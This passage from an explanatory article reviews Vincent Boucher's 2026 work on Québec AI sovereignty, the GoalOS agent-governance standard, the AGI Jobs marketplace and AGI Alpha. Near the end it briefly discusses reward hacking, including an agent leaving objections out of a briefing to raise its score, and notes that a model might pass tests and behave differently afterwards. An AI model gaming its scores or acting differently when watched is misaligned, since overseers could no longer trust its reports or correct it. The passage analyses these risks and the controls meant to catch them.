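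That made it hard to pursue the good disagreements among the speakers. The neuroscientist Christof Koch called his talk "Don't look (anymore) at neuroscience for help with AI", while Adam Marblestone, on the same panel, spoke on using neurotechnology for AI. Pearl wanted to build knowledge into machines, but his fellow panelist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had written a well-known essay against doing so. Synced and VentureBeat report both men's positions but no exchange between them.

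The wide range of guests did at times bring out points that two computer scientists arguing alone could easily have missed. The clearest example was Kahneman, whose book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* calls quick, intuitive thought System 1 and slow, deliberate thought System 2. AI researchers had adopted the distinction, often treating neural networks as System 1 and symbolic reasoning as System 2, and Bengio had used it in the title of a lecture shortly before the 2019 debate. Kahneman told the 2020 audience that people may have adopted the idea "more than it should have been". According to gigasquid's summary, his point was that human System 1 includes a model of the world, which goes well beyond what AI had at the time.

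The 2022 event had just as many speakers but more real argument. Clune asked why anyone should abandon scaling when each GPT model had fewer flaws than the one before. Choi replied that ChatGPT was no larger than GPT-3 and had improved because of costly human feedback, evidence that bore directly on Clune's forecast.

Some caution is warranted because Marcus moderated the 2022 debate while also arguing his own case and betting against a speaker. It isn't clear how he and Boucher divided the work or who chose the guests, but several guests shared Marcus's preference for hybrid systems. The near-consensus he reported afterwards may partly reflect the guest list, so it is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

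There is no sign of a fourth debate. *MONTRÉAL.AI Events* listed only three as of June 2026, and Montreal.AI's Eventbrite account shows nothing upcoming. The events page is weak evidence by itself because it still presents December 2022 as an upcoming date.

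## What Boucher says about AI in 2026

In 2026, Boucher's central claim is that AI is becoming "strategic infrastructure" and that Québec should build and control its own. On the home page of his newer site, *Sovereign intelligence. Institutional command*, he writes that the decisive question is "control over capability", not access to tools. Quebec.AI makes the same case at greater length in its undated *Sovereign Manifesto*, available in English and French. The manifesto is unsigned, but its wording matches his site closely enough to treat it as his view.

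According to the manifesto, AI will organize work, knowledge, security and "public legitimacy", and Québec will use it in any case, so the important question is whether Québec will also build, govern and own some of it. On *MONTREAL.AI. Memory, debate, provenance*, Boucher calls advanced AI a civic, economic and cultural transition as well as a technical one.

Language is probably the best reason for Québec in particular to want this. The manifesto treats French as a carrier of law, memory and economic participation. Large foreign models already write good French, but their developers have less reason to get Québec's civil law or local institutions right.

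The manifesto is weaker on how to achieve its goals. It has no budget, no target for computing capacity and no account of who would pay. The first item on its agenda is to "secure strategic access to compute", although Boucher says access is not the decisive question.

Boucher is far from alone in his concern about digital sovereignty. In June 2026 Québec's government signed an exploratory agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and the minister responsible cited "our vision of digital sovereignty". The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the agreement involved no money or contractual commitment. The government shares some of Boucher's aims, but here it turned to an established model developer.

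### "Sovereign" and "AI-First"

On *QUEBEC.AI. Frontier. AI‑First. Sovereign*, Boucher defines sovereign AI as "capability under control", which covers strategy, infrastructure, data, deployment, governance, security and the value created. A hospital that sends its records to a chatbot run abroad, for example, has access to AI, but the supplier can change the model, raise the price or withdraw the service. If the hospital runs a downloaded model on its own computers, it controls the data and the deployment, but not how the developer trained the model. Sovereignty in this sense comes in degrees, and Boucher doesn't specify how much is enough.

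In the manifesto, an "AI-First" company redesigns work "from the intelligence layer outward". It would start from the work that autonomous agents can do, then arrange its data, staff and approvals around them. These agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, such as finding sources, running calculations and drafting a report. An ordinary company might instead give its staff a writing assistant and leave its procedures alone.

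Each finished job is expected to leave behind prompts, checklists and templates that improve the next one. Mistakes can accumulate too, because an error in a template will reappear in every job that uses it. Much of Boucher's 2026 writing is about preventing this.

### Conditions for work done by agents

On his home page, Boucher lists seven requirements for "machine work": identity, permission, validation, evidence, settlement, reviewability and human-governed oversight. *GoalOS* (Boucher, 2026) develops most of them into a proposed technical standard.

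In the manifesto's flagship use case, an established company adds a layer of agents that produce research, plans, risk maps and recommendations. Quebec.AI's *Proof Room*, a public page about evidence, narrows this to one task, a briefing for executives. Suppose the executives want to know whether to open a plant in Ontario.

The company first registers each agent's identity, operator and powers so it knows which agent is doing what. It then signs a commitment that sets the goal, budget, deadline, permitted tools, required tests and approval rules. For example, the agents might be allowed to read sales data but not to email suppliers.

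After the agents draft the briefing, validators check its quality, evidence, risks and compliance before anyone relies on it. The manifesto doesn't specify whether validators are people or programs, which matters because a second AI model may miss the same errors as the first.

The system saves a "proof packet" as evidence, with the tools used, the outputs, the test results, the errors and the cost. The full record stays private, and a blockchain stores only its hash, a short digital fingerprint. If someone later alters the record, the fingerprint will no longer match. But a match doesn't establish that the original record was true or complete. When Boucher writes "proof", he generally means this kind of documentation.

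Settlement means paying for accepted work and returning or keeping any deposits. Reviewability means that someone else can examine the job afterwards. In *AEP-002 Evidence Docket Standard*, Boucher (2026) lists what a reviewer should be able to learn from the file, including who authorized the work, what failed and what the company can still undo. People oversee the whole process. They set the limits, handle difficult cases and can stop or reverse a change.

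GoalOS adds a test for deciding whether the company may reuse a new method, such as the way its agents prepared the briefing. It starts with a score:

PG = w₁(quality gain) + w₂(transfer) + w₃(verified value) + w₄(evidence integrity) − w₅(added cost) − w₆(risk) − w₇(coordination overhead) − w₈(rollback debt)

Each w is a weight. "Transfer" is how well the method works on other tasks, and "rollback debt" is presumably how hard it is to undo. Besides scoring above the threshold, the method must have valid proof, passing test results, a risk below a fixed ceiling, a way to reverse it, a plan for a small trial and authorization for its intended scope. The period for objections must also have ended.

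This design is sensible because a high score can't make up for having no way to roll back. But Boucher gives no values for the weights or thresholds, so two companies could apply the rule to the same method and reach opposite decisions. The rule also doesn't explicitly require a person's signature, although the original commitment can include one.

The *Proof Room* overview follows the executive briefing from the initial question to an archive of reusable material. It names no company and does not compare the briefing with one prepared in the usual way. The manifesto requires real tasks, baselines and independent review for stronger claims, so the overview is best read as an illustration of the method.

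### AGI Jobs

AGI Jobs is a marketplace that applies several of these conditions to paid work on Ethereum. Montreal.AI describes the process in *AGIJobManager · Genesis Mainnet Console*, the web interface for one version:

1. An employer posts a job and deposits the full payment in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain.
2. The first eligible agent to apply gets the job and posts a bond, a deposit that it can lose.
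3. The agent submits a link to the finished work before the deadline.
4. Validators post their own bonds and vote to approve or reject the work.
5. If the work passes and the time for challenges runs out, anyone can trigger payment. Otherwise the job may go to a dispute, which a moderator can resolve, or end in a refund.

Participants use a digital token, $AGIALPHA, for payments, validators' rewards and bonds. Agents and validators normally identify themselves by showing that they own a name in the Ethereum Name Service, which links readable names to blockchain accounts. The name identifies the account but doesn't reveal which AI model, if any, the account uses. Montreal.AI's terms define an agent as "any person or entity", so a human could do the work.

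The bonds give validators a reason to vote carefully. But a validator on the losing side can forfeit part of the bond, so the bonds also reward predicting how others will vote, which can differ from judging the work well. Validators also see only what the agent submits. An agent's share of the payment can depend on which NFTs it holds, which has no obvious connection to the quality of its work.

On *We Choose to Ascend with AGI*, Montreal.AI lists Ethereum contract addresses for three versions of its marketplace. Genesis is the basic version, Employer Burn emphasizes the employer's upfront cost more, and Prime adds a separate process for choosing an agent. The addresses and the console suggest that working code exists, but Montreal.AI doesn't give the number of completed jobs there. Anyone could count them, since Ethereum's records are public and the Genesis contract issues the employer an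 NFT for each successful job.

Human oversight in AGI Jobs depends heavily on the contract's owner, who can pause the system, change its settings, block participants and appoint moderators. The documentation for a related codebase, *AGI Jobs v0 (v2)*, advertises the owner's "unilateral, auditable control" over the platform. An emergency stop is useful if agents misbehave, but it requires users to trust the owner, and the GoalOS standard itself lists capture by insiders as a threat.

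### AGI Alpha and GoalOS

AGI Alpha is a broader plan for groups of agents that find and exploit inefficiencies, from mispriced assets to undiscovered materials. Its public documentation, *AGI-Alpha-Agent-v0*, credits Boucher with the term "meta-agentic", which describes an agent whose main job is to create, select, evaluate or reorganize other agents.

The code exists, and its documentation includes instructions for installing it and running its demonstrations. The documentation labels the finance, biotech, manufacturing and policy agents "Prod", presumably for production. But the disclaimer at the top, which is more accurate than those labels, calls the whole repository a "conceptual research prototype" and describes AGI as an aspiration.

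One sample forecast has AI capability rising from 0.88 in the first year to 0.98 in the second and 1.00 in the third. These numbers match a standard S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻⁸ᵗ), at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the user enters the 8. The column for affected industries is empty. The demonstration shows that the program runs, but gives no reason to trust its forecasts.

AGI Alpha is also a useful test of what Boucher means by sovereignty. It builds on software from three American companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but can also run offline with downloaded models. A Québec user could control the data and deployment while still depending on models developed elsewhere.

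In *Solving α-AGI Governance*, Boucher argues that self-interested agents will settle into a single cooperative Nash equilibrium if each stakes some tokens and values the future enough, with a discount factor (γ in Boucher's cheat sheet) of at least 0.8. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

That would be surprising, because patience usually makes many equilibria possible in repeated games, including bad ones. The stakes might change this, but Boucher says he has proved the theorem and doesn't include the proof. He also reports six million simulated rounds. A simulation can show that agents following certain rules end up cooperating, but it can't rule out every other equilibrium.

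GoalOS is newer and, in one respect, more modest. It revises the instructions, checks and records around AI models, but its product page, *A model can answer. An agent can act. An institution must prove*, says it "does not modify AI models". Quebec.AI still markets it as "recursive self-improvement", which in AI research usually means AI helping to build more capable AI.

The page also presents a series of automated "proofs". One coordinates 160 specialist agents in 20 business roles, with no customers, private data or human review. It uses no API keys, the credentials that programs normally need to call a commercial AI model, so the specialists are probably simple simulated units. The dollar amounts on the page, some in the trillions, are benchmark scores, not revenue. These runs can test the software's logic, but they can't show that human oversight works, because no humans take part.

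### How far this addresses AI safety

Most of these proposals are ways to control deployed agents by limiting what they can do, recording what they did and reversing changes that go wrong. Such measures are useful whatever an agent's aims are. In the GoalOS threat model, Boucher sensibly assumes that agents, evaluators and operators may all be mistaken, hostile or colluding.

Alignment, or making AI pursue what people intend, is a different problem. Boucher comes closest to it when he discusses reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For instance, an agent scored on how persuasive its briefings are might leave out the strongest objections. His remedies include tests the agent hasn't seen, control cases that should fail, checks on later outcomes and referral to a person.

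These would catch many failures, but they filter an agent's work without changing what its model has learned to pursue. A capable model might recognize a test, pass it and behave differently later. Rollback helps only when the damage is reversible. In the governance document, Boucher lists a risk of less than one in a billion per action, but he provides no test data that could support such a precise number.

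The manifesto, the two technical standards and Boucher's home page contain no position on catastrophic risk from AI or on a pause in development. The closest the home page comes is a line about institutions that can "govern capability before capability governs them". Montreal.AI calls for "governance before recursive scale", which implies that governance should come first but gives no point at which developers should stop. Boucher directs readers to LinkedIn for his current thinking, so he may have taken a position there.

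### From "world leader" to "sovereign"

As of April 2024, Boucher's stated goal on his older site, *Vincent Boucher*, was for Quebec.AI to make Québec the world leader in AI by 2030. The 2026 manifesto drops the deadline and the goal of world leadership. It instead calls for Québec to be a "builder of capability" and a "sovereign participant", and it gives more attention to ownership, language and evidence.

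Boucher's ambition has not shrunk much. In a copy of its company page, *Québec Artificial Intelligence*, Quebec.AI still aims to take the province "from AI participation to AI leadership", and the *Proof Room* looks ahead to "civilizational-scale productive capacity". But Boucher now explicitly qualifies such language. The GoalOS standard states that it does not claim to have achieved AGI or guarantee a return, and it lists results that would count against the approach, such as simpler methods doing as well on the same budget.

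This makes his technical claims easier to test than they were in 2024, but his goal for Québec is harder to check. The earlier goal, "World leader by 2030", was vague about how to measure leadership, but it had a date. The manifesto doesn't define how much capability would make Québec sovereign. Boucher doesn't explain the change, though it fits the wider political interest in digital sovereignty.

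### Clients and outside assessments

Quebec.AI offers strategy advice, redesign of business processes, agent infrastructure, security and executive education. It says it works "selectively" on high-impact projects. Neither the company page nor *Press & Media* names a client, a partner or any staff member besides Boucher, and the selected press coverage is about him and the debates, not the company's work. Quebec.AI may still have clients, since consultancies often keep them confidential, but outsiders have no named project to examine. In June 2026 the GoalOS standard still disclaimed any production results from external customers.
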